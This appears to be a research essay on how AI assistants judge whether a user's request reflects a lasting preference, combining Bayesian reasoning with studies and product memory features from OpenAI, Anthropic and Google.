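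The prior probability that a user has a lasting preference matters as much as the request. One request raises a prior of 0.05 to only 0.24, and a prior of 0.5 to 0.86. Nobody seems to have published good figures for how many users have a lasting preference of this kind, so an assistant would have to estimate the prior.

### When the situation explains the request

Now suppose the user adds that the manager hates long emails. Almost anyone in that situation would ask for a shorter version, whatever their own preference. If the chance of the request is 0.9 with or without a lasting wish for brevity, the request doesn't change the probability of such a wish, which stays at 0.2. Statisticians call this explaining away, because learning of one sufficient cause gives us less reason to believe in another. According to Jennings, an essay written under pressure is uninformative about the writer's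 views only if whoever assigned the position ignored those views and the pressure was equally compelling for writers of every view.

Most situations push people towards a request without making it inevitable. Walker and colleagues represent this by adding the influence of the situation, s, to the influence of the person's disposition, d:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

Here a is the probability of the act. In their example, a museum visitor leaves a donation. Generosity is measured on a scale where the average visitor scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. An observer should estimate the donor's generosity at 0.39 if nobody was watching, 0.08 if a member of staff had pleaded for money, and 0.75 if there was no donation jar.

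The same formula can be applied to the email. The row with no pressure uses the earlier chances of 0.1 and 0.6, and the others add or subtract pressure from the situation:

| Situation | s | Chance of a request without a lasting wish | Chance with one | Probability of a lasting wish after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient enjoys long letters | −2 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Nothing special | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
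| The recipient is busy | 2 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| The recipient hates long emails | 4 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

An assistant learns the most about a user from a request that goes against what the situation calls for. The request in the last row is good evidence for a rule about this manager, but almost no evidence for a rule about all emails.

The details of a request can suggest a preference opposite to the request itself. In Jennings's model, what people do under pressure falls between what they want and what the situation requires. A writer who is strongly instructed to criticise something but criticises it only mildly probably favours it. If company policy requires 50-word emails and a user asks for 150 words, the user may well prefer longer emails than the policy allows.

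### Why similar requests can narrow the scope

A lasting wish for short emails might cover emails to one manager, all emails or everything the user writes, but the calculation so far has treated these as a single possibility. More requests can make a broad wish less likely, even though they make a lasting wish of some kind more likely.

Suppose the user writes 40 emails a month, 10 of them to the manager. The assistant is sure that the user has a lasting wish, and thinks it equally probable that the wish covers only the manager's emails or all 40. If the wish covered everything, requests should turn up across all the recipients, and only a quarter of them would concern the manager. Three requests in a row about the manager would then be a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 64. If the wish covers only the manager's emails, there is no coincidence. Psychologists who model how people generalise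 from examples call this the size principle. When a hypothesis h covers |h| cases, and the examples are a random draw from those cases, the probability of n particular examples is:

P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

Each new example therefore makes a smaller hypothesis that fits all the examples more likely relative to a larger one. In the email case, the probability that the wish extends beyond the manager falls from 0.5 to 0.2 after one request, to 0.06 after two and to 0.015 after three. Varied examples support a broad rule, because a single request about an email to a client would rule out the narrow hypothesis.

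The principle depends on how the assistant comes to see the examples. A user may write to clients and friends without help and paste in only the emails to the manager. Every request will then be about the manager whichever hypothesis is true, so the probability of a broad wish should stay at 0.5. An assistant that sees only part of what someone writes can easily infer too narrow a preference. It has better evidence for a narrow preference if it has also helped with emails to other people and the user left those long.

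### Evidence from other situations and other users

For a new user, the prior has to come from other people. Here, a hierarchical model has levels for one situation (emails to the manager), one user (all of that person's emails) and all users. Evidence at one level also changes expectations at the others, though by less.

In a standard version of such a model, the share of emails that the assistant should expect a user to want short is:

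expected share = (m · μ + k) / (m + n)

A user has asked for shorter versions of k out of n emails. Across all users, the average share of emails that get this request is μ, and m measures how alike users are. When m is large, most users are close to the average, so the assistant should give the average more weight.

Suppose the average share is 0.2. If people are fairly alike, with m at 5, one request on one email raises the user's expected share to 0.33. If people are sharply divided, with most wanting either nearly all their emails short or hardly any, m might be 0.5, and the same request raises the expected share to 0.73. In the more uniform population, it would take ten requests on ten emails to reach 0.73. So how much one request reveals about a person depends partly on how much people differ, which an assistant can't learn from that person alone.

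The formula also works when a user has a new recipient, with the user's own average replacing the average across all users. People seem to generalise in a similar way. In the shape-naming experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, players trusted a label more widely once it had worked with several partners.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) suggests a related way to share information across users, which is to infer a user's topics and style from a few queries and then choose a language model for them based on the preferences of similar users. This should help most at the start, when the assistant knows little else about the user. It will mislead the assistant about people whose preferences differ from those of the users they resemble, and the mistake will take longer to correct if the system gives the resemblance a lot of weight.

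### How sure an assistant needs to be

A probability of 0.6 doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because the two possible mistakes can differ greatly in cost. Let p be the probability that the wish is lasting, C_over the cost of generalising wrongly and C_under the cost of failing to generalise. Treating the wish as lasting has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_over, because it is a mistake only when the wish was local. Treating it as local has an expected cost of p · C_under. The first is smaller when:

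p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and one request is enough in the earlier example. If an unwanted short email is three times as annoying as repeating the request, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the assistant should wait for a second request.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to skip the confirmation before it deletes some files. Wrongly treating that as permanent could destroy work, while asking for confirmation again takes one click. If the first mistake is 50 times as bad as the second, the threshold is 0.98. Even if each request were as strong as in the email example, it would take three to pass the threshold, and they would reach only 0.982. That margin is too small to mean anything, because the inputs were guesses. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, an assistant has little reason to infer lasting permission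 from separate requests, since the user could simply state it.

The assistant can apply the threshold to each possible scope separately. It might be sure enough to keep emails to the manager short but not to shorten a project report. The formula covers only the choice between the two readings, but the assistant could also ask the user.

### Inferring preferences from flight bookings

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of calculation to requests that people wrote. It starts from the idea that "I'd like the JetBlue flight" both picks out a flight and suggests that the airline matters to the user. If the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, a system that looks only at the choice might conclude that the user likes expensive flights. The wording makes that preference less likely, because the user mentioned the airline and not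 the price.

The researchers paired up online workers to play a booking game. One player received a hidden set of preferences over eight features, such as airline and price, and described the best of three flights to the other. The same preferences then applied to new sets of flights in later rounds. The model of the speaker mixes two motives:

P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

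Here u is what the user says, θ is the user's preferences, and M is the set of flights on offer. P_action describes a speaker who only wants the right flight this time, and P_reward describes one who wants to convey their preferences for the future. The balance between the two is set by α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness and fixed at 0.5.

The models then used the preferences they had inferred to choose from 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The combined model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% using only the flight that the user's words pointed to and 57.8% using only what the words said about preferences. Perfect knowledge of the user's preferences on three of the eight features would have given 60.2%. The wording helped most when there were few requests. The choices became more useful later, because people kept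 mentioning the same strong preferences, while each new choice also revealed something about the features they hadn't mentioned.

The correct balance between motives varied from one request to the next. If the researchers had known which motive to rely on each time, accuracy would have reached 62.9%. But as they point out, a user who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may only be using the name to identify a good flight. This is the problem of scope again, and setting α to 0.5 leaves it unresolved.

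The game was easier than ordinary use in that players earned points for helping their partner choose well in later rounds, which gave them a reason to describe lasting preferences. The evaluation also used only the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813. But the game was harder in that the preferences were random, so the model couldn't rely on general tendencies, such as most people liking cheap flights.

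### Whether chat models can tell which context matters

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this question for chat assistants. In its main example, a researcher wants help with a paper. The researcher prefers to focus on classical methods with one co-author, Dr. Chen, because of past disagreements, and on computational methods with another, Dr. Park. A model sees eight earlier conversations and a new request that mentions one of the co-authors, and has to work out which preference applies.

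The 756 histories are split equally into three groups. In the simplest group, at least one earlier conversation shares the context and preference of the new request. The second group adds a conversation in which the user had the opposite preference in a different context. In the third, the user previously had the opposite preference in the same context but changed their mind. Another model, GPT-4o, broke the true preference and the tested model's version of it into separate requirements and compared the two lists. Recall is the share of the true requirements that the tested model found, and precision is the share of its proposed requirements that were correct. Partial matches count as half.

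None of the ten models reached 50% precision or 65% recall. Kim and colleagues then repeated the test with only the conversations that shared the current preference:

| Model | Precision, all eight conversations | Recall, all eight | Precision, relevant conversations only | Recall, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 60% | 63% | 81% |
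| GPT-4o | 37% | 52% | 57% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 31% | 47% | 60% |

The large improvement suggests that finding the relevant context was the main difficulty, although precision stayed at 70% or below even without distractions. The mistakes fit this explanation. Among 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% used a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B more often ignored the history and guessed from the new request alone. Following a preference was easier, and most models scored above 9 out of 10 for it when Kim and colleagues told them what the user wanted.

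Most models did best on users who had changed their minds, which surprised the researchers. The relevant conversations tended to come last in those users' histories, and the models generally did better when the relevant material was near the end. Favouring recent conversations works when a preference has changed, but fails when the latest conversation was about a different person, such as when yesterday's was about Dr. Park and today's is about Dr. Chen.

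Summarising each conversation first, as a memory system might, raised the smallest model's score by 13 points but barely improved the strongest models' scores. The gain came mostly from recall, so the summaries helped models extract preferences but not identify which one applied.

The ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, and current models would very probably score higher. But newer evidence suggests that the underlying difficulty remains. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models hold back stored preferences that would be inappropriate in messages to third parties. Even frontier models struggled, and those that followed preferences more faithfully also applied them more often where they didn't belong. Neither reasoning ability nor prompts asking the models to be selective fully solved the problem. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the models treat preferences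 as rules that apply everywhere.

How a user expresses a preference should also matter, since a direct statement is stronger evidence than a passing remark. In the test in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), users may state a preference directly, mention it in context, show it through their style or reveal it in feedback on an experience.

### What silence is worth

The simulated users in CUPID keep giving feedback until they are completely satisfied. Real users often stop earlier, so an assistant has to decide what their silence means. In the email example, a long draft accepted without complaint lowered the probability of a lasting wish from 0.6 to 0.4. That calculation assumed that a user with a lasting wish would accept only 40% of long drafts without complaint. But someone who has already asked once may not bother to ask again, may shorten the email themselves after copying it,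 or may never read the draft closely. If such a user accepts 80% of long drafts without complaint, the same silence lowers the probability only to 0.57.

A user's silence about a short draft is even weaker evidence. Suppose that after one request for a short email, the assistant assumes the user wants short emails in general and makes the next one short without asking. If users with that lasting preference accept short drafts without comment 95% of the time and other users do so 90% of the time, the user's silence raises the probability of a lasting preference from 0.6 to only about 0.61. The assistant has also stopped writing long drafts, so it can't test its guess by seeing how the user responds to one.

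## What do today's assistants keep from a conversation?

Assistant products differ in what they store about a request like Monday's. They have also changed what they store several times since 2024, mostly by keeping more information that users never asked them to keep.

### Saved memories in ChatGPT

When OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it "pick up details itself", according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In one of its examples, a user has explained that they prefer meeting notes with headlines, bullet points and action items at the bottom, and ChatGPT writes later notes that way. The announcement has no example of the harder case, in which a user asks for bullet points in one set of notes without stating a general preference.

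ChatGPT kept these saved memories as a list of short entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) says that ChatGPT wrote them only during conversations and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Real chat histories, however, suggest that ChatGPT often saved things on much weaker cues.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The users requested copies of their data, as European data protection law entitles them to do, and donated them to the researchers. The files show each time ChatGPT ran its memory tool, so the researchers could trace every saved entry back to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the users. In the conversations that produced these entries, about one message in eleven led to a new one.

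The researchers then searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the search words the paper lists are all English and 60% of the users lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The listed words also leave out "from now on", which a user can say to ask for something lasting. But even if the search missed two requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created 88% of the entries unprompted.

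Dash and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT's entries were faithful to what users had written. On average, 84% of an entry's wording appeared in the user's messages or in earlier entries. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were undeserved, because the judge did not have access to files that users had uploaded.

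A saved entry can be accurate and still be useless outside the task that produced it. One user, apparently designing a political system, mentioned having "already reverted the senate's ability to dissolve the house in this model". ChatGPT saved that fact, and the judge gave the entry the top rating, although it records only one revision to one project. Overlap in wording is an even weaker test of whether an entry applies beyond one task, because "user wants emails short" shares most of its words with "I want this email short".

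In another case, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The judge rated this weakly supported. The guess is reasonable, since most people who ask for similar bands probably like the original, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else. The entry doesn't include the request, so a model that reads it later can't reassess the guess.

About half of the entries mentioned the user's state of mind, and 73% of those recorded a desire, which in this study includes preferences, wishes and goals. Dash and colleagues count desires as durable, unlike emotions, and conclude that ChatGPT favours lasting information over passing states. However, they sorted the entries by type and did not check how long each one stayed true. One user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy during the day, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve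 his energy levels by adjusting his diet. He may have had that long-term goal, or he may only have needed ideas for the week's shopping.

### From a list to a profile

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which reviews past chats and updates a summary of the user. This lets ChatGPT retain details that nobody asked it to remember. A system that reads many conversations together can better judge how broadly a request applies, because it can check whether a user asked for short emails once or every week. But it can also treat a few jokes as evidence of a character trait.

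In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to print everything under four headings in its hidden summary for his account. He had sometimes told ChatGPT to play a character for fun, and the section headed "Assistant Response Preferences" contained a note that the user requests "entertaining personas (e.g., a highly dramatic pelican or a Russian-accented walrus)". Another part of the summary described him as an "avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", though Willison commented that he had other interests too.

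The summary was more careful than these phrases suggest. It described the user as "sometimes" taking a theatrical approach and always expecting practical content underneath. It also dated the pelican conversations to between June and October 2024, so a model given the summary the following May had evidence that the interest might have passed. Willison had worried that a silly conversation would influence later ones too much, but conceded that the model showed "quite good taste" in what it kept.

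When Willison asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. He also had to repeat an experiment on guessing where a photo was taken, because earlier chats had already given ChatGPT the area. In both cases, the information was true and lasting but didn't belong in the task.

Willison's main complaint was that he lacked control over the new summary. He could read the old list and delete entries from it, but at the time he could not do this with the summary. He wanted a memory that stayed within a project (a group of related chats with its own instructions), and OpenAI released this feature in August 2025.

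### The 2026 version and what OpenAI tests

OpenAI announced a third version on June 4, 2026, in which dreaming largely replaces the saved list. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's explanation that saved memories went stale and could contradict one another, as with "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". These two conflict only if neither has a time limit. A runner with a sprained ankle may be back in training within weeks, but a list without durations can't represent that. The new system revises its text as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore is rewritten in the past tense after the trip.

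Revision is less welcome when the stored text is a rule. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person says they had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the switch to a memory summary disruptive. Saved memories stayed the same until someone changed them, whereas OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that information drawn from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. Users who want fixed wording can write custom instructions, which apply to all conversations, or switch back to saved memories where OpenAI still offers them.

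OpenAI sorts preferences into three kinds:

- instructions about how ChatGPT should respond, such as "don't bring up Stan again"
- personal preferences or constraints, such as "I'm vegetarian"
- implicit preferences, as when someone who lives near San Francisco would want local suggestions.

In each example, the user's words point beyond the current task. "Again" refers to the future, being vegetarian is a habit, and people seldom move house. "Cut this to 100 words" also tells ChatGPT how to respond, but it doesn't indicate how long it should apply, so the examples don't help decide whether to store it. Even the clear examples have unstated limits. A vegetarian may be cooking for guests who eat meat, and someone who is tired of hearing about Stan may still need his name on the list for a meeting.

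In the same post, OpenAI sets three aims for evaluating memory: carrying forward useful context, following preferences and constraints, and staying current. It reports that the new system does better on all three, with a "substantial lift" in staying current. For the first aim, it describes asking questions that require a fact about the user and rewarding answers that use the fact correctly. For the second, it checks whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. An assistant that applied every stored preference to every request would do well on both tests.

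The third aim covers one form of over-generalising. If a user says "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight", an assistant that still suggests restaurants in Singapore after the trip has made the mistake of relying on an expired fact. But OpenAI's published description of good memory, including all three aims, doesn't cover a preference that is still true but doesn't fit the task, such as a liking for short emails when the user is writing to an old friend. OpenAI may well test for this separately.

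One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how strongly a stored preference can affect an answer. The user prefers hotels with strong air conditioning and would choose a quiet dinner over a crowded bar. When asked for help with a trip, ChatGPT calls air conditioning the "hard gate" for choosing a hotel. It also recommends restaurants with reservations over Singapore's open-air food centres on the first night, because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". The user may have been that emphatic on earlier trips. If not, ChatGPT has turned a preference into a requirement, and only the user could notice the change.

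### Claude, Gemini and a coding assistant

Claude saves notes under separate topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It does this on its own and when a user says "remember this". The notes cover things such as the user's work, the people in their life and their "communication preferences and working style". Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives an example close to Monday's email. A user asks Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, to draft an update for their manager, and it "already knows who that is and how she likes updates written". The preference is the manager's, so there is no reason to apply it to anyone else. An example in an announcement can't show whether Claude usually attaches preferences to the right person.

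By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or religion. This protects privacy, but it excludes some of the most durable facts about a person. A user with a gluten allergy has to mention it each time they ask for recipes, unless they turn on a setting that allows such notes. OpenAI has a similar policy against remembering sensitive details unprompted. However, Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the saved entries they studied contained data in the law's most protected categories, most often about health. The exact share is uncertain because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample.

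Gemini users can write standing instructions themselves. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". A newer feature, Personal Intelligence, also draws on past chats and, if the user connects them, on services such as Gmail, Google Photos and YouTube. Google says Gemini checks whether any of this could help answer each prompt. In June 2026, 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* reported that the voice mode had begun to use memories of past chats too.

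Connected services let Gemini draw conclusions from what people do as well as from what they ask for. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes a search through old restaurant reservations "to understand what you love". But people also book restaurants to please clients or parents. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that a user loves golf, when the user goes there out of love for a son who plays. The readers who took an assigned essay for its writer's own opinion made a similar mistake. Google suggests telling Gemini "I don't like golf". That removes the wrong conclusion but doesn't mention the son, and the user might still want a hotel near a golf course for him.

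Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, has the most explicit controls over scope. It separates instructions the user writes, in files named CLAUDE.md, from notes Claude writes for itself about corrections and about approaches the user has confirmed. A CLAUDE.md file in the user's personal folder applies to every project on the computer, and one in a project folder applies to that project. A user can also limit a rule to certain folders or file types, and Claude Code then loads it only when Claude works on matching files. Researchers have proposed attaching similar limits to ordinary memories.

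Claude, by contrast, keeps a separate set of its own notes for each project by default. If a user says "always use pnpm, not npm" (two programs that install code packages), Claude saves this to the current project's notes, so "always" comes to mean "always in this project". A programmer who wants pnpm everywhere has to put the rule in the personal file instead. The note stays until the user or Claude edits or deletes it.

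Anthropic advises users to write a rule when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they retype a correction from the previous session. This is sensible, since a repeated request is much stronger evidence of a lasting preference than a single one. But the rule is only text in the context window. Claude may not follow it, and may choose arbitrarily between two rules that contradict each other.

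| Product | What it keeps automatically | Standing instructions from the user | Ways to confine memory | What the user can see and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary based on past chats and other sources | Custom instructions | Project-only memory; temporary chats | An editable summary, which may omit details |
| Claude | Notes by topic, added during chats | Project instructions; requests to remember something | A memory for each project; a switch for each chat | All notes, which the user can edit or delete one by one |
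| Gemini | Information from past chats and connected services | Saved instructions | A switch for each chat; temporary chats | Saved instructions, which the user can edit or delete; other information goes only with its source |
| Claude Code | Notes on corrections, working preferences and ongoing work | CLAUDE.md files and rules | Separate notes for each project; rules for particular files | All notes and rules, as plain text files |

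The separation between a project and other chats can also change. In August 2026, Anthropic described each Claude project as having a separate memory. By November, Claude could also use a project's notes in chats outside it, and Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* told users who wanted full separation to turn off a setting called "Use account memory". Someone who had used a project to keep one client's preferences out of other chats would need to know about that setting.

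### Correcting what an assistant has kept

Most of these controls work on whole notes or chats, so it's awkward to correct only when a preference applies. A Claude user who finds "prefers emails of about 100 words" can rewrite it as a note about the manager. A ChatGPT user can highlight part of the summary and type a correction, but OpenAI warns that the summary doesn't include everything memory can draw on. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the source.

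ChatGPT can also list sources below an answer, such as a past chat or a saved memory, and the user can mark each as relevant or not relevant. This suits cases where ChatGPT applies a preference too broadly, because the user can object to one use of the preference without denying that they hold it. The list may be incomplete, though, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether marking a source changes how ChatGPT treats it later.

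Users can prevent an assistant from saving a note by switching memory off beforehand. Claude and ChatGPT's temporary chats both require this choice before the first message. That works for users who know in advance that they want nothing remembered, but it doesn't help someone who decides halfway through a conversation that one email should be shorter, and who may want Claude to remember everything else. Gemini lets users turn off personalisation of the current chat partway through, but Google notes that Gemini can still use that chat to personalise others.

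When a user deletes a chat with Claude, the notes that came from it remain, and the same can happen with ChatGPT's saved memories. If the user wrote "just for this one" in the chat and the note left that out, deleting the chat removes the only evidence that the request was local, while the note still applies. If Gemini is connected to another service, a user who wants information removed has to delete the relevant chats and also disconnect the service, since either could supply the information again.

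### What the developers' rules leave open

Product pages describe what the software can store. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish rules on how their models should interpret a request.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their final goals and from the unstated standards a good answer should meet. In Monday's request, the immediate desire is a 100-word email, the final goal may be to get a decision from the manager, and the unstated standards include keeping the deadline in the text. These can last for different lengths of time. The word limit may apply only to this email, the wish to be understood by the manager could last as long as the job, and the standard of not losing deadlines applies to nearly everyone. The distinction helps a model do the current task, but it doesn't determine which part should be saved in a note. The advice against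 reading requests too literally or too liberally doesn't determine this either, because a model could follow it perfectly on Monday and still not know what to carry over to the next draft.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules, developers' instructions and users' instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when they conflict, the model should give priority to the "letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking one. This ranking can't settle a conflict between what a user asked for on Monday and what the same user would want on Friday, because both have the same rank. For instructions of equal rank, the Model Spec lets a later one replace an earlier one that it contradicts or makes irrelevant. But a user who opens a new chat and pastes in another draft hasn't contradicted anything, so the rule doesn't establish whether Monday's request still applies.

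The Model Spec also covers instructions that leave out details. A model working as an agent should fill them in itself while taking care over effects on the outside world, which matters most for approvals. One of the details users most often leave out is how long an instruction lasts. When the model fills this in and stores the result, it becomes unclear how much authority that result has. "Prefers short emails" may be ChatGPT's summary of a remark about one draft, and a later model that treats it as an instruction from the user gives the software's guess the user's authority.

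## How does the scope of a remark get lost in memory, and how can it be recorded?

Suppose a user who normally drinks cow's milk has a guest coming and tells a shopping assistant, "Add two cartons of oat milk, for this delivery only." The assistant gets the order right, but it may add oat milk again the following week if its memory system doesn't record "for this delivery only."

A typical memory system extracts statements from a conversation, consolidates them with what it already holds, stores the result, and retrieves some of it for later requests. The limit can drop out at any of these steps:

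| Step | What the system does | How the limit can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Picks out statements worth keeping | The model writes "wants two cartons of oat milk" |
| Consolidation | Merges related statements | This order and one for another guest become "prefers oat milk" |
| Storage | Adds, replaces and deletes entries | The new entry replaces "buys whole milk" |
| Retrieval | Selects entries for a new request | The search finds the order but not a separate entry containing the limit |

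The mistake at the storage step does the most damage because the system also loses the lasting preference, so a later model can't infer that oat milk was the exception.

In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on several of these steps separately, using 3,065 invented conversation histories reviewed by human annotators. At extraction, open-weight models captured an average of 15% of the entries they should have, and proprietary models 18%. The standard was demanding, since the median reference memory had about 324 entries. But when maintaining a memory, the models also got about four in five of their deletions wrong. At retrieval, the leading models put a relevant entry first for 85% to 89% of questions, but even the best model found only about 70% of the entries needed. A limit stored separately from the order it belongs to therefore has a good chance of being lost.

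### Notes that gain authority

Consolidation can also remove the record of who made a statement. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. The system keeps a claim but drops the details of its source that limited what an assistant may do with it. If a user mentions living in Seattle, an assistant may reasonably update their profile. If the only source is a third party's report, the assistant should check before doing so. Both cases can produce the note "The user lives in Seattle", and a model that reads the note later can't tell which source it came from.

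To measure this, Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories from 50 customer-service conversations. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim. In the other, the same claim comes from a tool, a document or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. The pairs cover seven ways a note can gain authority it shouldn't have. For example, an assistant's suggestion may become the user's decision, or a procedure in an outside document may become a standing rule. The researchers combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing memory systems, with seven language models.

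Notes gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems left out 74% of these claims, stored 18% with too much authority and stored 8% with their limits intact. So a system can have a low error rate because it forgets most things. When the researchers required the models to keep the claim, the share stored with too much authority rose from 22% to 56%. Telling the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed lowered that share to 10%, and they still kept the claims.

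Zhan and colleagues then gave models ready-made notes and tasks that required a tool call. When the notes had no information about the source, models acted on unauthorised and authorised claims about equally often (50.3% and 49.4%). Describing the source in the text of the note reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label for the claim's authority reduced them to 5.8% and slightly increased authorised actions.

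The labels also worked when a model assigned them. In a test that ran from conversation to action, they cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. The share of authorised tasks completed stayed at about 40%, because labels can't restore claims that the system never stored.

A scope label would be harder to assign, because software can look up who wrote a message but has to interpret the message to know how long a request lasts. In this system, a model only had to find the message that supported a note, and the label then depended on who wrote that message. Anything the user had stated counted as authorised, so "two cartons of oat milk" would get the strongest label with or without "for this delivery only".

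### Rules for what to store

One way to avoid losing a limit is to keep one-off requests out of lasting memory altogether. Tao and colleagues wrote detailed rules for this as part of the instructions for annotating their conversations. Anything other than a record of an event has to pass four gates:

- Explicitness: the user stated or confirmed it, and the assistant didn't infer it.
- Correct subject: the entry is about the right person or thing, so that a fact about a friend doesn't become a fact about the user.
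- Future value: recalling it in another conversation would change an answer, a decision or an action.
- Irreplaceability: the assistant couldn't easily get it from public knowledge, documents or live tools.

The rules also list signs that never prove by themselves that something is lasting. These are the word "like", the present tense, a single repetition, the assistant's own paraphrase, one success or failure, and one purchase, order or complaint. The list includes paraphrases because if the assistant replies "Sure, you like your emails short" and the user doesn't object, a memory system could later mistake the assistant's sentence for evidence of what the user likes.

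Under these rules, an annotator would record the oat-milk order as an event without adding a preference. The rules also exclude format requests that matter only in the current exchange, such as Monday's request to cut an email to 100 words. But "from now on default to answering me in Chinese" counts as a preference the first time the user says it. Entries must also keep any conditions, durations and exceptions, so "no coffee after 2pm" can't be shortened to "no coffee".

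The list of weak signs is more useful than the gates for judging scope. "Wants short emails" would pass the third gate because recalling it would change later emails, but a wrong note would change them too. The exclusion for one-off format requests only helps an annotator who has already decided that a request is one-off.

On a score that combines precision and recall, models averaged about 50% when extracting the user's standing rules on how the assistant should work, 25% for facts and 16% for events. One-off orders count as events. The user loses little if a model forgets such an order completely, since the harm comes from remembering the order but not its limit.

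### A field for scope

A memory system could instead store the one-off request together with its limit. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, start from the idea that memory should express what the assistant believes about the user, whose preferences may change. Let z be the user's preferences and circumstances, o what the assistant observes, such as a request, and H the whole history. The assistant's belief b after interaction t is:

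bₜ(zₜ) = p(zₜ | Hₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | zₜ) ∫ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(zₜ₋₁) dzₜ₋₁

The integral adjusts the previous belief for the chance that the user's preferences have changed. The factor in front then gives more weight to the preferences that best explain the new observation. In the earlier email example, one request raised the probability of a lasting wish to 0.6. Suppose that, before the next email, a user who has the wish has a 10% chance of losing it, and a user who doesn't has a 5% chance of forming it. The probability falls to 0.56, and a second request raises it to 0.88, compared with 0.9 if preferences never changed. A longer gap between the requests would further reduce the effect of the first.

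Lu and colleagues separate how credible a belief is from whether it matters to the current request. A user's liking for gardening is equally credible whether they ask for a train ticket or for weekend ideas, but it should affect only the answer about the weekend. The best memory for a request is therefore the one that leads to the answer or action with the lowest expected loss, which is how badly it serves the user on average.

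It is easier to choose what to store when the request is already available. Suppose a history contains two unrelated yes-or-no facts and the memory has room for one. A system can always store the right fact if it has the request first, but if it has to choose beforehand, it will answer wrongly at least a quarter of the time.

HabitusMem doesn't calculate any of these probabilities. A language model, which Lu and colleagues call the writer, produces short text records with four fields:

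| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Claim | A fact, preference or constraint |
| Evidence | The observations behind the claim, such as particular messages |
| Scope | The situations in which the claim should guide the assistant |
| Status | Active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it |

In the paper's example, the record of an oat-milk order has the scope "this delivery only". The record keeps the exact quantity but shouldn't influence later orders. When the user asks for dinner, the writer passes on their bland diet and the hospital address for their late shift, but leaves out the oat milk and a vegetarian preference that concerns the user's partner.

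The writer works from the saved conversations, not from earlier notes, and produces new records whenever the history or the request changes. So one bad note can't permanently replace the wording that would correct it. But the writer can read only so much text, and for one of the two benchmarks it reads just the beginning of each history. If the user mentions a limit after that point, the system misses it.

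#### How the writer learns

The model that writes the memories is a version of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It first learned the format from 1,598 memories written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It then trained on 18,529 examples that paired a history and a request with a target memory, which began with the preference that mattered for the request.

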